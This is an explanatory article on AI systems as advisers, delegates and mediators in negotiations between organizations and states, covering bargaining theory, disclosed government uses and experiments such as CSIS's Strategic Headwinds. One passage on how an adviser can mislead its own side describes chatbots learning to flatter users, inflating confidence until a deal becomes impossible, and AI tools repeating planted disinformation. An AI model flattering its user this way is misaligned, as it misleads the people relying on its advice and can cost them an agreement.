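# AI mediation and negotiation support between organizations and states

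## Why parties miss agreements that would suit them both

AI mediation and negotiation support is the use of artificial intelligence to help organizations and governments reach agreements, from supply contracts between companies to arms treaties between rival states. Recent proposals mostly build on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can read, reason about and write language. Much of a negotiation is already text, such as mandates, offers and draft clauses.

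An AI system can take one of three roles in a negotiation. An AI adviser helps one party prepare or decide but does not speak for it. For example, it might read a supplier's past contracts and suggest what to ask for. An AI delegate makes and answers offers on behalf of one party. An AI mediator works for all the parties and, unlike a judge or an arbitrator, cannot impose a result. A party, or principal, is the organization or state whose interests are at stake, not the lawyer, diplomat or program that acts for it.

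The case for using AI in any of these roles starts from the claim that parties in ordinary negotiations often miss deals that all of them would have preferred to what they got. This happens for several reasons, and a tool that addresses one may not help with the others.

### Positions, interests and the bargaining range

A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the reason it wants it. Rowe observes in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a set of MIT course notes, that bargaining over positions may bring one side more profit in the short term but can miss possible gains because neither side learns what the other wanted. In 1978 Israel and Egypt both demanded control of the Sinai peninsula, and no border could have met both demands. Israel's interest was security and Egypt's was sovereignty. The peace treaty of 1979 returned the Sinai to Egypt and limited the forces Egypt could station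 there.

A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still accept, which depends on what it could do instead. In its guide to the *reservation price*, the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School tells negotiators to list every plausible alternative to a deal, estimate what each is worth, and base their reservation value on the best one. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. If the seller of a house will take no less than 400,000 and the buyer will pay no more than 430,000, any price in between suits both. If the buyer's limit is 390,000, the range is empty, and they can't agree unless at least one reservation value changes.

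When price is the only issue, every thousand the seller gains is a thousand the buyer loses. Adding issues can allow joint gains, which make at least one party better off and no party worse off. In Rowe's version of the house sale, the seller could leave the curtains, which the buyer would love to have and the seller does not care about, and the buyer could easily wait to move in until the seller's school year ends. Negotiators call finding joint gains "creating value" and dividing them "claiming value".

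Suppose A and B are negotiating over two issues, X and Y. Getting its way on X is worth 70 points to A, and getting its way on Y is worth 30. For B, X is worth 30 and Y is worth 70. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 35 + 15 = 50 points. If A gets its way on X and B gets its way on Y, each gets 70. Both do better because each gives up the issue it values less.

Parties can miss a better agreement even when their talks succeed. If walking away is worth 40 points to each side, both the even split and the trade lie inside the bargaining range. A and B can therefore sign the even split, be satisfied with it, and never find out that the trade would have given each of them 20 more points.

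The same example shows why negotiators keep their priorities to themselves. If A tells B that X matters most and that it will accept as little as 40 points, B can demand all of Y and two-fifths of X. B then gets 82 points and A gets 42, which is better for A than walking away but worse than the even split. Openness helps create value, but it also makes it easier for the other side to claim that value. Much of the later discussion of AI mediators concerns this tension.

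### Trades that nobody finds

Sometimes A and B miss the 70–70 deal because neither looks for it. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) ran two studies of how accurately negotiators judged each other's interests. Most participants began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own, as if A assumed that B also cared most about X. Those who found out early what the other side wanted earned more than those who found out late, and most of the learning happened in the first few minutes. A substantial number of participants never noticed when the two sides wanted exactly the same thing, and settled for something else.

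Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on deals that were worse for both people than another deal readily available to them. They found that such deals were pervasive and that people sometimes settled for them even when they realized their interests were compatible. Telling two parties what they have in common may therefore not be enough, and someone may still have to propose the better deal.

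Studies of people negotiating alone may overstate how much companies and ministries miss, because these organizations seldom send one person. In the experiments in *Team negotiation* (Thompson, Peterson and Brodt, 1996), joint profit rose when at least one side was a team. Teams exchanged more information, judged the other side more accurately and found more trade-offs than people negotiating alone. But organizations also face far larger problems. Twenty issues with three possible outcomes each make about 3.5 billion packages, too many for any team to read through. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a proposal from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists the conditions under which talks most often fall short of the best outcome: little time, many parties, and information that is hard to exchange openly.

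All three AI roles can help parties find trades they would otherwise miss. An adviser can question its own side about priorities before the talks open, without anyone else's cooperation. A delegate can try many more combinations of offers than a person has time for. A mediator that hears both sides' priorities can compare whole packages and draft the one that suits both, which in the example is the package worth 70 to each side rather than 50. More computation could plausibly help because parties miss these trades through limited search and attention.

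### Private information and the incentive to bluff

Other failures would remain even if the parties could find every possible agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides and both would gain by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. War is an extreme case of failed bargaining, but the logic is general. Fearon notes that it exactly parallels work on why litigants go to trial instead of settling.

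In his model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the two sides' costs, the range of A's shares that both prefer to war runs from p − a to p + b. The width of this range is the total cost of fighting, so such a deal exists whenever war costs anything. This result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side enjoys gambling over the stakes.

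Parties that are too optimistic about winning can fail to see the range. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. After subtracting its 0.1 cost of fighting, A expects 0.7 from a war and demands at least that much. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for itself, so it offers A at most 0.5. No share satisfies both. Such disagreement prevents a deal only when the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs of fighting. Here they differ by 0.4, and the costs total 0.2.

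On a strict view of rationality, people with the same information reach the same probabilities, so sensible leaders whose estimates differ this much must know different things. Fearon argues that they don't simply pool what they know, agree on the odds and find the deal because each side also wants a good deal, and so has reasons to exaggerate or hide its strength. His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan might have gained by showing Russia how strong it was, but Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely.

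Uncertainty about the other side's costs can also prevent a settlement, even when both sides agree on the odds. As before, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.1, but now A cannot observe B's cost, which is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B will accept a demand of 0.7 whatever its cost, so A can be sure of getting 0.7. B will accept a demand of 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3, and will otherwise fight, which is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 therefore brings A an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so A does better to demand 0.9 and accept a 40 percent risk of a war that neither side wants.

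A could ask B how much a war would hurt. B would say "very little" whether or not that was true, because that answer would lead A to demand less, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in this model, such talk does not change the risk of war as long as A does not pick its demand at random. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To be believed, a party has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops, and that can itself make war more likely.

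An AI mediator could remove one of the two reasons parties withhold information. Each side could report its estimates and limits to a system that shares them with nobody and proposes a deal only if one exists, which is close to what Forethought means by confidential processing of private information. Japan, for example, could in principle have shown its plans to such a system without showing them to Russia. But if the proposal depends on what a party reports, the party may still gain by distorting its report, and no procedure removes that incentive in every case. Using a delegate doesn't help much either, because the delegate has the same reasons to bluff as the party it represents.

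Advisers may matter more here than the theory of rational war suggests. If leaders often disagreed about their chances because each side had private information about military strength, an opponent's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. He took this as a sign that limits on reasoning may account for more of the disagreement than private information does. An adviser that produced realistic odds could reduce that part of the disagreement, though a leader set on optimism might not listen. Forethought suggests that forecasting systems with strong track records could bring the two sides' expectations closer together if both trusted them.

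### Promises that nobody can rely on

A deal can also fail when both sides have complete information, including where the bargaining range lies. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the deal to a fight, but at least one will have reason to break it later, and no higher authority can enforce it.

His main case is a shift in power. In a simple example, two sides dispute a prize that yields 1 every year. Both value next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. If they fought this year, each would have an even chance of winning the prize for good, and each would lose 1 from the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side. Sharing the prize equally forever is worth 5 to each, so both can see that a bargain better than war exists.

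From next year, however, A would win a war with probability 0.8. War would then be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, so A could cut B's share to 0.1 a year without provoking a fight. Even if A hands over the entire prize this year, B can expect at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, whereas attacking now is worth 4. So B attacks, although equal sharing would have been better for both. In general, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than b(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on next year's share, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and b is B's cost of war.

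Large advantages from striking first have a similar effect. In a version of the single-prize example with costs of 0.1 each, A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55. Some agreements are still better for both sides than war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by attacking first.

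A mediator could announce the equal split at the outset and change nothing, because B's problem is A's future conduct. That problem calls for other tools. One is verification, or checking that a party does what it agreed to do, which Forethought lists separately from negotiation tools. Verification helps somewhat, but A in the example does not need to cheat in secret, because it grows stronger and openly asks for more. B needs a way to respond in time, or terms that keep A from using its new strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may itself want to give away or limit the sources of that strength to avoid an attack. Devising such terms is again a search problem, so an adviser or mediator might help. Competition between AI developers has some of this structure, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to it, giving most weight to commitment.

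Fearon's list of causes leaves out trades that nobody finds, because he assumes that leaders would find them. The list includes private information, commitment problems and indivisible issues, such as which of two princes should take the Spanish throne. He gives indivisible issues less weight because states can usually add money, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Where they cannot, the obstacle tends to be domestic politics. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery, for example, gives each side a fair chance of winning, but it works only if the loser accepts the result.

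### Who speaks for a party

The analysis so far assumes that A and B each have a single set of interests. Fearon states this assumption openly, and sets aside cases where a leader enjoys the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. But real organizations and states are coalitions, and their ministries, boards and voters disagree about what the shared interest is. In a company, for example, the sales department may want a contract signed this quarter while the legal department wants the liability clause changed.

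Disagreement within a party can spoil even the simple trade of X for Y. Suppose A is a government, and its 70 points for X and 30 for Y average the scores of two ministries. The defence ministry gives X 95 points and Y 5, while the trade ministry gives X 45 and Y 55. If A takes X and gives up Y instead of accepting the even split, the defence ministry's score rises from 50 to 95 and the trade ministry's falls from 50 to 45. The deal benefits both A and B overall, but the trade ministry may be able to block it.

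Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international bargaining as a two-level game. National leaders negotiate with each other while also having to win formal or informal ratification at home, and a move that makes sense at one level may be ruinous at the other. In one of his examples, Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the US Senate refused to approve it. Domestic divisions are sometimes useful, however. A leader who would be punished politically at home for backing down can make a threat or promise that foreigners believe. This is one of the costly signals Fearon lists.

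For an AI system, the difficulty arises before bargaining starts, when someone has to tell it what the party wants. If the defence ministry supplies the priorities, the system will recommend giving up Y in return for very little. If the trade ministry supplies them, A needs some of Y as well as X for the deal to beat an even split. Averaging the two sets of priorities also means choosing how much each ministry counts. An adviser can point out the disagreement, and could even mediate between the ministries before the government negotiates with anyone else, but someone with the authority to speak for A still has to set the weights.

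## AI as adviser to one side

An adviser is the easiest of the three AI roles to introduce because a party can use one without the other side's consent or knowledge, and a person still makes every decision. Once someone with authority has decided what the party wants, the adviser can help at each stage, from the first reading of the files to the last check of the text.

### From the files to the final draft

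An LLM advising one side can start by reading the record of a negotiation, summarizing it, sorting it by issue and listing what each party has demanded so far. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) gives the example of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which required processing 55,000 public comments and mapping the positions of 193 countries. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), Slunkin, a former diplomat, wants the US State Department to have models that read decades of cables, memos and treaty texts, then brief negotiators on what the other side will probably say and which concessions have come up before. Most of what he describes is a proposal rather than a working system.

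The next task is to work out why the other side wants what it demands. Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain for access to people in conflict zones, have standard templates for this. With one, the Iceberg, they start from the counterpart's stated position and work down to the motives and values beneath it. In the Sinai talks, Egypt's demand for the whole peninsula would go at the top and its interest in sovereignty underneath. Another template sorts facts and norms into those both sides accept and those they dispute. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation*, had GPT-4 fill in such templates from case notes. It took seconds, while negotiators need from hours to more than a week.

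An AI adviser can also play the other side. Staff give the model the other government's past statements and instruct it to answer as that government would, so that negotiators can test arguments and see which objections it raises. Slunkin imagines a later stage in which two models, one for each side, simulate thousands of negotiations. Diplomats might then learn, to use his made-up figure, that mentioning a 1963 treaty together with an offer on oil and prisoners raises the chance of a deal by 34 percent. A real system could easily produce such a figure, but it would be based on deals between two models and would be informative only if the simulated counterpart behaved like the real one.

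An adviser that suggests offers relies on the same guess about the other side. In the earlier trade of X for Y, an adviser that assumes B has the opposite priorities will recommend that A ask for X and give up Y. But if B also values X at 70 points, B will refuse, because the offer is worth only 30 to B and walking away is worth 40. An adviser could also look for issues to add to the negotiation. The Belfer Center's *2026 faculty award winners* (2026) describes a project by Harvard computer scientist Ariel Procaccia that would use AI to generate new issues and policy links, and so enlarge the set of possible agreements.

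During talks, an AI adviser can compare each new draft with the negotiators' instructions. Suppose a ministry has told its delegation to accept inspections only with 30 days' notice, and a new draft says "reasonable notice". The adviser can flag the clause before anyone agrees to it. This task is much narrower than predicting a foreign government's behavior, and a person can check the result by comparing the two passages.

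### What governments have disclosed

Slunkin writes that diplomats already use AI to prepare briefing books, draft bilateral agreements and test their own arguments, but the named examples are more modest. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace, had ChatGPT write his talking points for a meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He compared them with the ones his department sent and found them "close enough to be scary." The Bloomberg columnist Karishma Vaswani (2026) writes that the State Department uses AI to translate documents and summarize information.

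The most direct public statement about using AI in bargaining came in November 2026 from Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy and one of the Kremlin's main contacts with Washington over the war in Ukraine. He told a Moscow conference that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". According to TASS's English report, *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he said a user can describe a possible diplomatic agreement, get the model's feedback, and then ask, "How can this agreement better reflect Russia's stance".

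News outlets disagreed about whether Dmitriev had said he used AI in his own negotiations. UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) reported that he was using it on the Ukraine deal itself, and UNIAN (2026), citing a Telegram channel, also wrote that he used it to prepare for talks. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*, Gândul and Minval (2026) noted that he had not specified whether he did. The Russian wording, which 72news.ru (2026) carried from TASS, supports the more cautious reading, because Dmitriev used the impersonal *mozhno* ("one can") and never "I". He may well use such tools, but his statement doesn't establish that he does.

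His example still illustrates well what a one-sided adviser is for. The prompt is designed to move a draft towards Russia's position, without regard to what Ukraine could accept. This helps Russia claim value if the revised text stays within the bargaining range, but there is no deal if it falls outside. The same tool could just as easily list the clauses the other side would resist most and suggest what that side might accept in exchange.

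Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has described his own system in far more detail. In his *Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (2026), he said he had assembled a personal assistant from free software and ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. His public write-up, *NanoClaw* (2026), calls it a "second brain for a diplomat". He feeds in speeches and transcripts, particularly his own, and the software stores the people, events and causes in them as linked entries. He can search these by meaning as well as by keyword, and ask the assistant questions over WhatsApp. It helps him with briefs, first drafts of speeches and parliamentary questions, and he said he had not dared to switch it off. He did not mention using it to form offers or plan concessions.

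ADST's *Negot[AI]tor* is a chatbot meant specifically to help American diplomats with negotiation. It draws on the oral histories that the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) collects from diplomats, and on the State Department's published series of historical documents. A user describes a current problem, and the bot looks for lessons in past cases and helps anticipate how others will respond. It won a hackathon at the department's training centre in 2025 and is still in testing. ADST promotes it mainly for education and training, and reports no use in live talks.

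This kind of help might matter most to states with few specialists. The Russian International Affairs Council makes that argument for the Cognitive Trade Advisor, a system whose assistant, "Adam", answers negotiators' questions about trade agreements. However, a richer opponent can usually afford a better adviser. At Harvard, the Belfer Center's *Computational Statecraft* project, formerly called Move37, is developing tools that combine language models with numerical simulators, and guidelines for institutions that want to use them. The Belfer Center (2026) scheduled a demonstration for April 2026.

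### What humanitarian negotiators wanted

Ma and colleagues give an early account of what working negotiators hope for and fear from AI. To test whether GPT-4 filled in templates consistently, they ran it 30 times on each of two real, anonymized cases. They then compared its output on one case with templates that practitioners had completed. The average similarity score was 0.93 for one template and 0.92 for another, where 1 is the closest match.

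The researchers concluded that GPT-4's templates were comparable in accuracy to the negotiators' own. That reading is generous because the score measures the overall similarity of two texts, and two texts about the same case will share most of their vocabulary even if one contains serious errors. An analysis that reversed one crucial fact, such as which militia controls a road, could score nearly as well as a correct one. Consistency doesn't rule out errors either, since a model can make the same mistake 30 times.

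The interviews with thirteen experienced frontline negotiators are more informative. The negotiators watched a video of the Iceberg tool at work and discussed their own methods. They wanted ideas for arguments and compromises they hadn't considered, and help getting through long, disorganized documents. One said, "I hope I have this right now." Some already used ChatGPT. The negotiators worried about confidentiality, invented content, Western bias in how the models portray other cultures, and the reactions of donors and the organizations that give them their mandates. Several thought negotiators come to understand a case partly by doing the analysis themselves, so reading a finished summary might leave them less prepared. The interviews don't show how the tool performs in use, because the participants only watched a video of it.

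The Harvard group's follow-up paper, *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on designing AI for context analysis, the first of the two needs. The group's continuing programme, the DtAK lab's *AI + Negotiation*, studies how LLMs' limitations affect the people who rely on them, and whether a negotiator's knowledge of the field can improve what a model extracts from documents. No published study of live negotiations has answered either question yet.

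### Advisers, coaches and delegates compared

A larger experiment measured results as well as opinions. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three, and analysed the 243 whose whole group finished. Each chip was worth a different, private amount to each player, so some trades could benefit both sides. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random.

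Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate chose and made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn, and they could not see whether others were using it. The table compares each game with earlier groups that had no AI. Those groups captured 53.7 percent of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 59.5 percent for groups made up only of AI agents.

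| Help available | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points | 1.00 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 0.10 |

The remaining 21 percent wanted no AI. People preferred the adviser by a wide margin, although the delegate produced the largest gain. The abstract describes that gain as significant, but it was not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The comparison groups also came from an earlier study. The result is suggestive but needs to be replicated.

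Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players asked the adviser for help with 55 percent of their offers and changed about three in ten of its suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31 percent of coached players altered an offer after getting feedback. But the filter can't explain the whole difference, because accepted offers made with AI help were about as numerous and nearly as good in the adviser games as in the delegate games. Most of the gap came from offers that people made without any AI, which were worth more in the delegate games. Perhaps players learned from the delegates' bolder trades, or perhaps the better bargainers preferred to play those games without AI. Time pressure may have mattered too, since the model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn and left advised players less time to think.

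The model bargained better than people did, but giving people its advice barely changed their results. As Balakrishnan said in his speech, "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability," so real negotiators, who answer to someone for the outcome, may have better reasons than chip traders to keep control.

### How an adviser can mislead or expose its own side

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to flatter its user. In a negotiation, flattery can prevent a deal. In the dispute from Fearon's model, each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.55. A will accept any share above 0.55 and B will concede anything below 0.65, so they can settle. If each side's adviser raises its confidence in winning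 by 0.1, A demands at least 0.65 and B concedes at most 0.55, so they can no longer settle. One precaution is to hide from the model which side is asking, or to ask twice, once as each side, and compare the answers.

Invented facts are easier to catch, if someone checks. If a negotiator cites a concession the other side never made, the other side will say so at once, and the negotiator will lose credibility. Falsehoods can also come from outside the model. Slunkin cites a NewsGuard study in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites 33 percent of the time. Those were older models, but any state that can publish in bulk can still use this method to try to influence its opponent's AI adviser. Dmitriev himself told his audience to verify the results every time, though checking a summary of several thousand pages uses up some of the time the tool saved.

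A party's reservation value is the most useful thing it can tell its adviser and the most damaging to leak. Balakrishnan gives his assistant only material that is public or that he has already curated, so a hacker would get little more than his phone number. Keeping the database on his own computer would not be enough by itself, because the assistant relies on Anthropic's Claude, which runs on remote servers. His rule suits speeches and briefs, but an adviser that isn't given the secret instructions can't check a draft against them. Ma and colleagues suggest that organizations run open models on their own machines, which keeps the files away from the vendor but leaves the organization to secure them.

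Even an honest and secure AI adviser relies mostly on what its own side has written down. Negot[AI]tor, for instance, draws on American diplomats and documents for its information about past talks. If A's files wrongly assume that B cares most about X, a simulation of B built from those files will repeat the mistake, and every rehearsal will seem to confirm it. Adding B's public statements helps only partly, since B has reasons to exaggerate in them. The missing information often has to come from people. One of the humanitarian negotiators described the key part of the job as touring the region and talking to groups at different levels, and another said that anyone building these tools should go to Nigeria and Myanmar and ask the field teams.

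## Searching for trade-offs and drafting a common text

After learning roughly what each side wants, an adviser or mediator has to find a deal. Negotiators have two established ways of doing this, and current AI projects borrow from both. One is to put numbers on each side's priorities and compare possible packages, and the other is to write a draft and keep revising it as the parties object.

### Scoring and comparing packages

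A package search begins with a list of the issues and the possible outcomes on each. Someone then scores every outcome for each party, discards any package that another package beats for everyone, and chooses among the rest. In the earlier example, A scores X at 70 points and Y at 30, and B does the reverse. If each issue can go to A, go to B or be split evenly, there are nine packages. The table shows A's points first and B's second.

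| | Y to A | Y split | Y to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to A | 100, 0 | 85, 35 | 70, 70 |
| X split | 65, 15 | 50, 50 | 35, 85 |
| X to B | 30, 30 | 15, 65 | 0, 100 |

70–70 is better for both sides than four of the other packages, including the even split, so those four can be ruled out. If walking away is worth 40 points to each side, 70–70 is the only remaining package both would accept. If it is worth only 30, both would also accept 85–35 and 35–85, and they would need a rule for choosing among the three.

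The mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the package that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u is a party's score for the package and d is its score for no deal. With no deal worth 30 to each side, 85–35 gives 55 × 5 = 275 and 70–70 gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, so the rule selects 70–70.

Adding up the scores would select the same package here, but the sum depends on the scale each party uses. If A scored everything out of 1,000, its totals for those two packages would be 850 and 700, and the sum would favor the lopsided deal even though A's preferences hadn't changed. The products would be ten times larger, so their order would stay the same. Nash proved that when parties can also share issues or draw lots, only his rule meets four conditions: no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for another, parties in identical situations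 are treated the same, the scale of the scores doesn't affect the result, and removing rejected options doesn't change which deal is selected.

The rule also gives more to a party that can do well without a deal. Suppose A's alternative improves from 30 points to 60, and the parties can divide Y in any proportion. A now gets 12 percent of Y as well as all of X, and the result moves from 70–70 to about 74–62. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate how good its alternative is.

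Software can search billions of possible packages without checking each one if a package's score is the sum of the scores for its terms, because it can then handle each issue separately. But issues often interact. A limit on the size of its army is much less of a concern for a country if allies station troops there, so someone has to score the two terms together. The number of combinations to score grows quickly as more issues interact.

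### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, devised Adjusted Winner, a procedure for two parties that needs only one list of scores from each. Each side divides 100 points among the issues. Suppose A gives three issues 60, 30 and 10 points, and B gives them 50, 10 and 40.

Each issue first goes to the side that scored it higher. A gets issues 1 and 2, worth 90 points to A, and B gets issue 3, worth 40 points to B. A must now hand something over until the totals match. It starts with the issue on which the ratio of its score to B's is lowest, because that costs A least for each point B gains. The ratio is 60/50 = 1.2 for issue 1 and 30/10 = 3 for issue 2, so A gives up a fraction t of issue 1, where

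90 − 60t = 40 + 50t.

So t is 50/110, or about 45 percent, and each side ends with about 62.7 points. Splitting every issue evenly would have given each 50.

No other division is better for both parties by their own scores, and neither would want to swap shares. A, for instance, values B's share at only 37.3 points. The parties also never have to divide more than one issue. These guarantees depend on honest scores, but a party that knows the other's priorities can sometimes gain by misreporting its own.

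Nash's rule gives a different answer. If each side gets zero points without a deal, A should hand over only 35 percent of issue 1, which leaves A with 69 points and B with 57.5. Adjusted Winner equalizes the totals, so it treats one of A's points as equal to one of B's, while Nash's rule does not require that comparison. Both results are efficient, so the choice between them depends on which idea of fairness the parties prefer. Parties should know which rule a mediator's software uses before they see its proposal.

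### One draft and many revisions

Parties that refuse to write down scores will often still criticize a draft. In the single negotiating text method, which Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School promoted, a mediator listens to each side and writes a draft that nobody has to accept. The mediator asks both sides what is wrong with it, revises it, and asks again. When the mediator can't improve it further, each side accepts or rejects the whole text.

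The best-known case is Camp David in September 1978. After Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt quarreled in their first meetings, President Jimmy Carter and his team carried drafts between them. Fisher and Ury write in *Getting to Yes* (1981) that the Americans went through some 23 drafts in 13 days. One of the two resulting frameworks led to the peace treaty of 1979.

The method works partly because objecting to a draft feels much safer than making a concession. The mediator also learns from each objection which changes would improve the deal for that party, and can search for trade-offs without asking the parties to put numbers on their preferences. But the search can get stuck if the mediator changes one clause at a time. Suppose party A cares more about X, party B cares more about Y, and the first draft splits both evenly. B will object if the mediator only gives A all of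 X, and A will object if the mediator only gives B all of Y. Both will prefer the new draft only if it makes the two changes together.

An LLM could run many such rounds. It could read each side's comments, redraft within minutes, and record which objection led to which change. It could start from several very different drafts so that one bad draft matters less, or test dozens of versions on simulated parties and show people only the best few. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine already does something similar for groups of citizens. It drafts a shared statement from their opinions and revises it after their criticism.

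Speed might matter most in a war. Mark Freeman of the Institute for Integrated Transitions, a peacebuilding organization in Spain, argues that quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires often work better than long, comprehensive talks. He told NPR that AI "can make fast-track negotiation even faster." AI could plausibly speed up the drafting, but Begin and Sadat also needed time to accept what they were giving up, and faster drafts would not necessarily have shortened that time.

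A negotiated text can become unwieldy when nobody controls it, as UN climate summits show. Delegates put unresolved wording in square brackets, and early drafts can contain hundreds of these brackets, according to Hindustan Times' *Square brackets and sleepless nights*. In the second week, pairs of ministers usually circulate compromise drafts. *Fossil Fools*, by Duckworth and Colunga, describes how countries at COP31, held in Turkey in November 2026, added their own demands to an overall political statement until it was six times the usual length. The summit ended without an overarching agreement. An LLM that answered every comment by adding a sentence would produce a similar document, so a drafting tool needs the parties' permission to leave things out.

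### Computers in earlier talks

Negotiators used computer models long before LLMs existed. During the Law of the Sea talks of the 1970s, states disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. In Fisher and Ury's account, India proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site and the United States wanted none. A model built at MIT estimated how any proposed fee would affect a mine's finances. It indicated that India's fee, due years before a mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible, but that companies could afford some initial fee. Both countries changed their positions.

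The MIT model addressed a factual question without requiring information about what either country wanted, and delegates came to accept it as objective. Answering a factual question is easier than estimating what a government would sign.

In a Belfer Center discussion, the mediator Jeffrey Seul recalled a later experiment, a virtual negotiation platform tried during the Sri Lankan peace process, and called it a precursor of today's AI tools. The peace process collapsed, and the war ended in 2009 with a military victory for the government.

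### Strategic Headwinds and the war in Ukraine

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has combined scoring and drafting in Strategic Headwinds, a project on the war in Ukraine. Work began during the Biden administration with guidance from White House officials, according to The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*. The CSIS unit responsible, the Futures Lab, has Pentagon funding for its AI experiments, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a 2025 NPR report.

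The Economist wrote that the project's model drew on 374 peace agreements and ceasefires. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (February 2025) reports 333 agreements from 1989 to 2018, taken from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. *Peace Agreements in Armed Conflicts* (Hogbladh, 2021) counts 355 in Uppsala's full collection, which goes back to 1975. The figure of 374 may include ceasefires from another source or later additions, but 333 is the number CSIS itself documented. The collection includes agreements that later failed, but not talks that never produced an agreement.

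To generate drafts, the researchers loaded the agreements and 79 news articles about possible Ukraine talks into a platform made by Scale AI. An LLM retrieved relevant passages from these files before it answered each question. They first asked it what past agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine, then what could block a deal. Finally, they asked it for three peace agreements of increasing ambition.

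The drafts had problems. The "minimalist" one called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of Russian forces from Ukraine, with no security guarantees or monitoring, so it demanded a major concession from Russia and offered almost nothing in return. The most ambitious draft included a mutual defense pact between Russia and Ukraine. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model dropped the pact, kept Ukraine "nonaligned" and let it join NATO later. CSIS acknowledged that it was unclear how those two terms were compatible. The model had clearly learned what peace agreements contain, but at this stage the project had no test of whether either side would sign one.

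CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* page describes a separate tool that estimates which parties would accept a given set of provisions. Policy specialists and people close to the negotiations rated 20 possible provisions on behalf of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe. For each party, they scored every provision from 0 to 10 on how well it served the party's interests, and again on how willing the party would be to compromise on it. CSIS used a statistical model to allow for differences between raters. It also estimated each party's reservation value, the minimum satisfaction level at which the party would accept a deal. Users pick provisions, see which parties fall below their minimum, and can ask the software to highlight better choices.

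The Economist describes a fuller version that drafts the agreement and also uses data from 45 experts who played a tabletop game about the negotiations. CSIS gave that version to American, European and Ukrainian negotiators. Russia was not listed as a recipient, so the system assists one side of the war, even though it looks for terms both sides could accept.

CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?* found some possible trades in its survey of experts. They rated the use of Ukrainian pipelines to carry Russian gas to Europe as highly negotiable and reasonably satisfying for all four parties, but they rated Ukraine's satisfaction with limits on its armed forces close to zero.

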